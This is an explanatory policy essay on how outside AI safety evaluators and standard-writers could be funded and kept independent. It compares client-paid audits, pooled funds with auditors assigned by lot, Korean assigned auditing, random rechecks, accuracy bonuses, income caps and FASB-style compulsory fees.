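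The rules for biometric systems, such as face recognition, are stricter. A provider can assess itself instead of hiring a notified body only if it fully applies harmonised standards that cover the legal requirements. If those standards don't exist yet, it needs a notified body, so delays in writing them could prevent providers from assessing themselves. For systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities will use, a public authority acts as the notified body, so the provider can't choose its own.

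AI inside a product such as a medical device goes through that product's assessment procedure. If a notified body must assess the device, its assessment also covers the AI requirements.

As with medical devices, the provider usually chooses and pays the notified body. The Act requires notified bodies to be independent of the providers they assess and bars them from consultancy work that would conflict with their judgement. It also calls for lower fees for small companies. The Act requires outside assessment for fewer products, which limits the damage a lenient assessor could do. It is doubtful that this is safer, because a provider judging its own hiring software has at least as much reason to be lenient as an assessor it pays.

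General-purpose models don't need a notified body. The EU's code of practice calls for developers to bring in independent outside evaluators for the most capable models, with exceptions, including one for a developer that searches openly and finds nobody qualified.

### Rules against conflicts of interest

Evaluators have tried to define independence more precisely than the laws do. AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for an outside evaluation. According to Adan and colleagues, the evaluator needs enough access, computing power and time, and must control the scope, the methods and the presentation of the results. Kalkar and colleagues add that people who own shares in the evaluated company, or whose immediate family does, should not take part in the evaluation.

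*Frontier AI Auditing* goes further by calling for mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, standard terms of engagement that stop companies shopping for favourable auditors, and cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction. Its many contributors include staff of METR, the evaluator Apollo Research and the commercial testing company UL Solutions, who know the work well but whose employers might be paid to carry out such audits.

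Disclosure leaves the auditor as dependent on the developer as before. Investors knew for decades that bond issuers paid the rating agencies, yet banks could still shop for top ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, as Kalkar and colleagues recount. A ban on owning shares doesn't remove this dependence either. For example, an evaluator with 40 staff, none of whom owns any shares, could earn 60% of its income from one developer. It could disclose this and comply with the ban, but 24 people might still lose their jobs if it lost the contract.

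Disclosure still has some value. Outsiders know that METR left out unflattering claims only because METR said so. If every report named who paid for it, researchers could also compare verdicts under different payment arrangements, as they did with factory audits. Standard contract terms should help more. If every developer had to give evaluators the same right to publish, no evaluator could win a contract by promising to keep quiet.

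Kalkar and colleagues would also stop IVOs from selling advice to the companies they assess. This ban would not address Accenture being a large customer of the company it evaluates, so regulators would need a broader rule if they regarded that as a conflict.

Stricter rules could leave too few people to do the work. The pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with developers' own staff and contractors. Suppose 200 people have the necessary skills, and 120 of them recently worked for one of six frontier developers, 20 at each. If every developer needed a team of 15 at the same time, the six audits would require 90 people. A rule that barred people only from auditing their own former employer would leave 180 candidates for each audit, which is enough. But developers might also refuse to show their secrets to people who had just left a rival. If they rejected everyone who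 had recently worked at a frontier developer, only 80 candidates would remain for the 90 positions.

The shortage is therefore a better argument against broad exclusions than against narrow ones. It might make auditors bolder, as a shortage probably did for European notified bodies. But a shortage protects AI evaluators less, because a developer that isn't legally required to have an audit can go without one.

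Training more people is the more lasting solution, but it also needs funding. Anthropic and Accenture's planned investment could produce many new evaluators, but they would learn the job inside a company they are supposed to judge. Kalkar and colleagues instead want public investment in training and certification, with requirements that tighten as the profession develops. Illinois's first compulsory audits are due in 2028, which leaves little more than a year to train auditors who have never worked for the developers they will examine.

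## Which ways of paying could protect strict standards and honest assessments?

Leading AI companies have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. If each company picks and pays its own auditor, client-pays assessment will become more common. The alternatives protect against different problems:

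| Way of paying | Stops firms choosing a lenient assessor | Stops assessors fearing the loss of a client | Changes who writes the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled payment, assigned assessors | Yes | Yes | No |
| Random rechecks | Partly | Partly | No |
| Pay for accuracy | Partly | Partly | No |
| Cap on income from one client | No | Partly | No |
| Compulsory fee for a standards body | No | No | If it pays for drafters |
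| Grants for public-interest experts | No | No | Partly |
| Publicly employed drafters | No | No | Yes |

No single funding arrangement covers both writing standards and assessing AI systems against them, so a government that wanted to protect both would have to combine at least two.

### A common fund and a draw

Kalkar and colleagues set out a fairly detailed scheme for pooled payment in AI. A law would make AI companies pay into a fund in advance, with larger fees for larger companies. One body would license independent verification organisations (IVOs), while a separately governed fund administrator would collect the fees, assign audits to IVOs and pay for them. Neither AI companies nor IVOs would help govern the administrator.

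Suppose three developers have annual revenues of $60 billion, $30 billion and $10 billion, and the fund needs $20 million a year. If each pays in proportion to its revenue, the fees are $12 million, $6 million and $2 million. Five IVOs hold licences, and each year the administrator draws three by lot, one for each developer. The three audits cost $6 million each, leaving $2 million for rechecks and administration.

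Each IVO then has a 60% chance of an audit next year, worth $3.6 million on average, whatever it concluded this year. If a developer instead hires its own auditor and renews the $6 million contract 90% of the time after a favourable verdict but only 50% of the time after a harsh one, a harsh verdict costs the auditor an average of $2.4 million.

The largest developer would pay twice the cost of its own audit and might object to subsidising its rivals. But if all three paid the same $6.7 million, the fee would be 0.07% of the smallest developer's revenue and 0.01% of the largest's.

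Assigning IVOs purely at random could also waste expertise. If only two of the five IVOs know how to test for biological weapons skills, a developer has a 40% chance of getting one of them. Kalkar and colleagues would therefore license IVOs for particular kinds of work and let specialists form a consortium. Qualified IVOs would submit plans, and the administrator would compare prices only among technically adequate plans. If several IVOs qualified, the administrator could rotate the work between them. This would help ensure that auditors are competent, but if only two IVOs qualified, a developer could guess fairly well which one would audit it next.

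Nobody has yet run the whole scheme. In Gujarat, auditors became far more honest when researchers assigned them and paid them centrally, but the researchers also rechecked their readings and raised the money themselves. Kalkar and colleagues' other precedents each lack an important part:

- American companies pay a compulsory fee to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), but the fee funds the body that inspects auditors. Companies still choose and pay the auditors themselves.
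- Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can require a review of a financial firm by a "skilled person" and can appoint the reviewer, but the firm under review pays.
- Clothing brands jointly fund factory safety programmes through the International Accord, but they join voluntarily.
- Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to fund its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about deleted posts, for six years. The board still relies on Meta to add money.

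The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large frontier developers to share the cost of administering the law. If a developer doesn't pay its share, the state can recover the money, according to the law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The fee pays for a state office, not for evaluators. Still, it shows that a legislature can make developers pay for oversight without letting them choose who does it, and the same method of collection could support a fund for audits.

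### Assigned auditors in South Korea

South Korea has tried the other half of the scheme, assigning auditors without a common fund. Since 2019, a company that has chosen its own auditor for six years in a row must accept one named by the financial authorities for the next three, according to Asia Business Daily's *Accounting Firms' Divergent Views*. The company still pays the auditor. The reform followed an accounting fraud at Daewoo Shipbuilding. Listed companies' average audit fee rose from 125 million won in 2017 to 283 million in 2021. Companies complain about the cost, but audits have become longer, so some of the extra money pays for extra work.

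Researchers disagree about whether assignment improves Korean audits. They often look at discretionary accruals, the part of reported profit that depends on managers' estimates, because managers can use those estimates to make results look better.

An older rule let the Korean authorities assign auditors to selected firms only. *Does auditor designation by the regulatory authority improve audit quality?* (2009) found lower discretionary accruals at those firms than at firms that chose their auditors freely. *Does Regulator Selection of Auditors Improve Audit Quality?* (2021) compared the same firms in years with and without an assigned auditor, and found no improvement. The second comparison rules out permanent differences between firms as an explanation. But if the authorities assigned auditors when firms were in trouble, the accounts may have been harder to audit in those years, which could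 hide a real benefit.

The 2019 system applies to companies on a schedule, so this problem is smaller. Kim and Kim found that the system was associated with better financial reporting, although the association depended on the auditor.

According to Asia Business Daily's *Accounting Association Also Raises Need to Ease Designated Audit*, discretionary accruals at companies due for an assigned auditor fell from 0.016 in 2018 to zero in 2019, the year before the new auditor arrived. Companies argue that the prospect of a replacement caused this improvement, rather than the government's choice of auditor. They have an interest in saying so because they want to choose their own auditors, but the explanation is plausible. An auditor who knows that another auditor will soon read the same files has a good reason not to leave anything embarrassing in them.

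Regular replacement might therefore achieve part of what a draw does while losing less expertise. But if developers picked each replacement, they could still look for a lenient one.

### What developers could still influence

Pooled payment takes some decisions away from developers but leaves others within their reach:

| Decision | Who would make it | Influence that developers keep |
|---|---|---|
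| Which IVO does the audit | Fund administrator | They can object to a conflict of interest or a missing qualification |
| When the IVO gets paid | Fund administrator, at agreed milestones | None, unless they delay the work |
| Whether the IVO gets more work | Fund administrator | They can complain about its work |
| Who can hold a licence | Licensing body | They can lobby over the rules |
| How large the fund is | A public body that approves the budget | They can lobby for a smaller one |
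| What evidence the IVO sees | The law and the audit plan | They hold the evidence and know what to ask for |
| What counts as a pass | A standards body, if it has set a limit | They may have written the framework that the IVO applies |

The licensing rules are probably the most tempting target, because a developer that can't choose its IVO has more to gain from making sure that every licensed IVO is acceptable to it. California has already seen a dispute of this kind over SB 813, its law on licensing IVOs. An early version would have created a standards commission and told the state to develop minimum safety standards, but legislators removed both provisions in August 2026. BSA, a trade association for software companies, welcomed the change in a letter. The letter shows which parts of the bill the industry disliked, though it doesn't prove that lobbying caused their removal.

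Developers could also refuse to pay. In the invented example, the largest developer supplies $12 million, or 60% of the fund. Without that money, the administrator would have $8 million, enough for only one audit. Kalkar and colleagues therefore call for payment in advance, legal enforcement and a reserve.

### Rechecks and pay for accuracy

Part of the fund could pay someone to repeat some of an IVO's work. This discourages leniency even if developers still choose their assessors, because an IVO that overlooks a problem risks exposure. Kalkar and colleagues propose checking a random sample of audits, along with the highest-stakes audits and those that attract credible complaints. If a conclusion lacked support, the IVO would have to redo the analysis at its own expense. Serious or repeated failures would bar it from new assignments.

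In the example, the remaining $2 million could not fund a second $6 million audit, but it could fund repeating a tenth of the tests at each developer, which would cost about $1.8 million. Repeating these tests should expose an IVO that invented results, but would be much less likely to expose one that stopped looking for a dangerous ability too early.

Who does the rechecking also matters. If the five IVOs check one another, a harsh reviewer might make a rival lose its licence and win some of the rival's work. But that rival may review it the next year, and five firms that deal with each other repeatedly could easily learn to be lenient. A government laboratory would avoid this problem but would depend on politicians for its budget.

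The PCAOB shows that a compulsory fee doesn't remove that dependence, because the government can still reduce the fee. The board inspects samples of auditors' work, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, approves its budget. The SEC cut that budget by 9.4% for 2026 and the fee companies pay by 18.4%, according to CFO Dive (2026). Jack Castonguay, an accounting professor at Hofstra University, expected that the board might have to inspect fewer audits.

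An administrator could also pay more to IVOs whose results hold up when someone repeats the work, as the Gujarat researchers did in the second year of their experiment. Kalkar and colleagues suggest a more cautious system of fixed payments for finishing each stage of the approved plan. They reject higher pay for favourable results, and also for finding more failures, because that would let an IVO profit by exaggerating trivial faults.

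Paying for accuracy in AI evaluations would need something to compare the results with. The fund could, for example, ask the IVO for a probability instead of a verdict. Suppose the IVO thinks there is a 30% chance that a second team, with more time, could get a model to break into a secure network. The fund pays a bonus of $1 million × (1 − error²), where the error is the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the second team succeeds and 0 if it fails. The IVO can expect $790,000 if it reports 30% (0.3 × $510,000 + 0.7 × $910,000), but only $700,000 if it reports zero to please the developer.

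The formula rewards honesty about uncertainty, but the second team might also miss the danger. An IVO that expected this could safely report a low figure. The bonus would also be hard to reconcile with some proposed rules. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, opposes any payment that depends on an evaluator's findings. The signatories were presumably thinking of payments for favorable findings, but their wording could also exclude a bonus for accuracy.

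The federal bill on licensing IVOs, the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would use the loss of a licence instead of a bonus. The Commerce Department would revoke an IVO's licence if a model it had verified turned out to be insufficiently safe. The IVO could keep its licence if it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer did not follow. This would give IVOs a strong reason to be strict, but they could also protect themselves by listing every conceivable weakness in every report, which may make it hard for developers to find the important ones.

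### A limit on income from one client

A simpler rule lets the developer keep paying its assessor but limits how much the assessor can depend on those fees. The EU has a mild version of this rule for financial auditing. An auditor that earns more than 15% of its fees from one listed company for three years in a row must discuss the risk to its independence with the company's audit committee.

There are so few frontier developers that a strict limit on the share of income from one client would cause odd results. An IVO that worked only for six developers and earned the same from each would get 16.7% of its income from each one, so it would need a seventh client to meet a 15% cap. A large consultancy would meet the cap easily, because AI audits would be a tiny part of its business.

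But large consultancies also tend to have other dealings with AI developers. The AI Evaluator Forum says that evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. Accenture, a paid evaluator of Anthropic, easily passes an income cap but is also the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool. An income cap therefore favours the firms that a ban on other business would exclude, and very few firms might satisfy both rules.

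A cap also doesn't stop developers from choosing a lenient assessor. An IVO that gets 5% of its income from each of 20 clients could attract all of them by being lenient.

The FRONTIER Act has no income cap. Developers would choose and pay a compliance auditor and, if they were large enough, an IVO as well. A developer could not make its auditor's pay depend on the results, and the two could not have a financial interest in each other. IVOs would have to report where their money came from. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the head of Congress's audit office would report every year on whether IVOs were independent of the AI industry. These reports might reveal dependence after it developed but wouldn't prevent it.

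### A compulsory fee for accounting standards

A compulsory fee can also pay for writing standards. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) writes the rules that American companies follow in their financial statements, and for decades it relied partly on voluntary contributions from companies and accounting firms. In 2002, after the Enron scandal, Congress replaced these contributions with a fee on companies that issue securities. The aim was an "independent, stable source of funding", according to the SEC's *FASB Accounting Support Fee*. The law, reproduced in OpenJurist's *15 USC 7219*, allows collection agents to bill companies on the board's behalf, so the board doesn't have to ask for donations.

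In 2024, 8,706 companies paid a total of $42.9 million, an average of about $4,900 each. Companies with a higher market value pay more. According to CFO Dive, the total fee has fallen to about $29 million for 2026, which covers just over half of the board's $55.3 million budget. The money helps pay a full-time board and staff, whereas most people who draft AI standards in Europe depend on an employer with other interests.

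The board's record suggests that the fee gave it some protection from companies but little from politicians. In 1994, before the fee, it abandoned a plan to make companies count employees' stock options as an expense, after strong opposition from business and the Senate. In 2004, it imposed the rule even though the House had voted to restrict it. The fee may have helped, but the Enron scandal had also made it harder to defend flattering accounts. During the financial crisis in 2009, the board relaxed its rules on valuing hard-to-sell assets three weeks after members of Congress threatened to act if it didn't.

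The SEC can also apply pressure through its annual review of the fee. It held up the board's budget for more than four months around the start of 2007, until the board agreed to give the SEC more say over the appointment of members. The SEC's *Order Regarding Review of Financial Accounting Standards Board (“FASB”) Accounting Support Fee* (2025) is a recent example of the review.

An AI standards body could charge the same kind of fee, but it would have far fewer payers. None of the 8,706 companies can do much harm by threatening to leave, whereas one of three AI developers might supply most of the money. The cost would be small, though. Twenty full-time drafters at $250,000 each would cost $5 million a year, or 0.005% of the three invented developers' combined revenue.

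Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory body for brokers. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have since discussed a body to test advanced models before release, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). FINRA's members fund it, but most brokers that deal with the public must belong, and the SEC oversees it. If AI companies could leave whenever they disliked a standard, their membership fees would give them much the same power as voluntary contributions did.

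### Public money for the people who draft

Governments can instead pay people with no product at stake to join the existing committees. The EU already funds groups that represent consumers, workers and others. *Inclusive AI governance* (Galvagna, 2023), a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, proposes widening the range of groups eligible for funding, giving more individual civil society experts grants to cover their travel and time, and creating a central hub to help newcomers contribute.

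The hub addresses a problem that grants alone don't solve. A human rights lawyer with a grant can afford to attend, but may still not know when to object or how to turn an objection into acceptable wording. Most experts Galvagna consulted saw prohibitive barriers to meaningful participation, including the time required, the complexity of the process and the dominance of industry voices. Galvagna doubts that more participation would settle the legal and political questions the AI Act leaves open. Her evidence comes from a small number of interviews and a workshop.

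If public employees drafted the standards, companies would have to persuade the drafters from outside instead of writing the text. The European Commission can already draft common specifications itself, though it hasn't done so for AI. But public drafting protects standards only if the government itself doesn't weaken them. National governments loosened the EU's road test for diesel cars, and an American intelligence agency apparently planted a weakness in a public encryption standard. Public drafters would also still need to learn from companies how AI systems fail.

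Solving that last problem requires a separate way to pay for evidence. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, gets money from both the US Environmental Protection Agency and vehicle manufacturers. According to Kalkar and colleagues, its research and review committees evaluate projects independently of the sponsors and of each other. A similar institute for AI could measure how often models help people do harm, so that a standards committee would not have to rely on developers' figures. The institute would still need developers to share records of how people use their models.

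### Donors' priorities

Organisations funded by philanthropy don't need money from clients or governments, but donors also have opinions. Many AI evaluators belong to a network that grew on money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its resources and focuses heavily on existential risks. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that these organisations are closely intertwined with one another, with charities and with the AI industry. For example, Page Hedley, who runs the evaluation group Guidelight, was previously an adviser at OpenAI and AI programme director at a philanthropic organisation. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that other critics have also attacked evaluators' ties to the movement.

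These ties probably don't make evaluators lenient, as fees might. A donor who fears that AI could cause a catastrophe has no reason to want a dangerous model to pass, and may even reward alarming results. The greater risk is that donors will fund tests for some dangers and neglect others. If they pay for ten teams to test for biological weapons and none to test hiring software for bias, biased software will go unnoticed even if all ten teams are honest.

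A common fund could correct some of this by paying for neglected tests. Kalkar and colleagues propose setting aside money for new methods and evaluators, and reviewing grants separately from licensing. Politicians or the administrator, rather than donors, would then choose the priorities, but the public could see the rules and object to them.

### Honest evaluators without a limit to apply

All of these arrangements work best when the evaluator has something definite to measure. In the earlier example, where three assessors honestly disagree about the right pass mark, drawing one at random raises the average mark from 25 to 50 out of 100 and removes the benefit of shopping for a lenient assessor. But a model that scores 30 still has a 30% chance of passing, depending entirely on which assessor the administrator draws. The developer would have good reason to complain if the model failed, and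 so would the public if it passed.

The FRONTIER Act could produce such disagreements. An IVO would have to judge whether a developer's precautions ensured that a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. The bill doesn't specify how to weigh a new medicine against a small chance of a pandemic. Each IVO would propose its own benchmarks and methods, subject to approval by the Commerce Department. Developers could choose between the approved IVOs. The department could reduce the differences by setting minimum requirements, but it would face the same scientific uncertainty.

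*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026), an account of outside evaluators' work, reports that evaluation methods are still immature. Kalkar and colleagues would start with requirements that evaluators can already check reliably and add others as methods improve. If no reliable method existed for a question, the IVO would have to say so. More money could pay for research, but the government would still have to decide whether a developer may release a model when an honest evaluator can't tell how dangerous it is.
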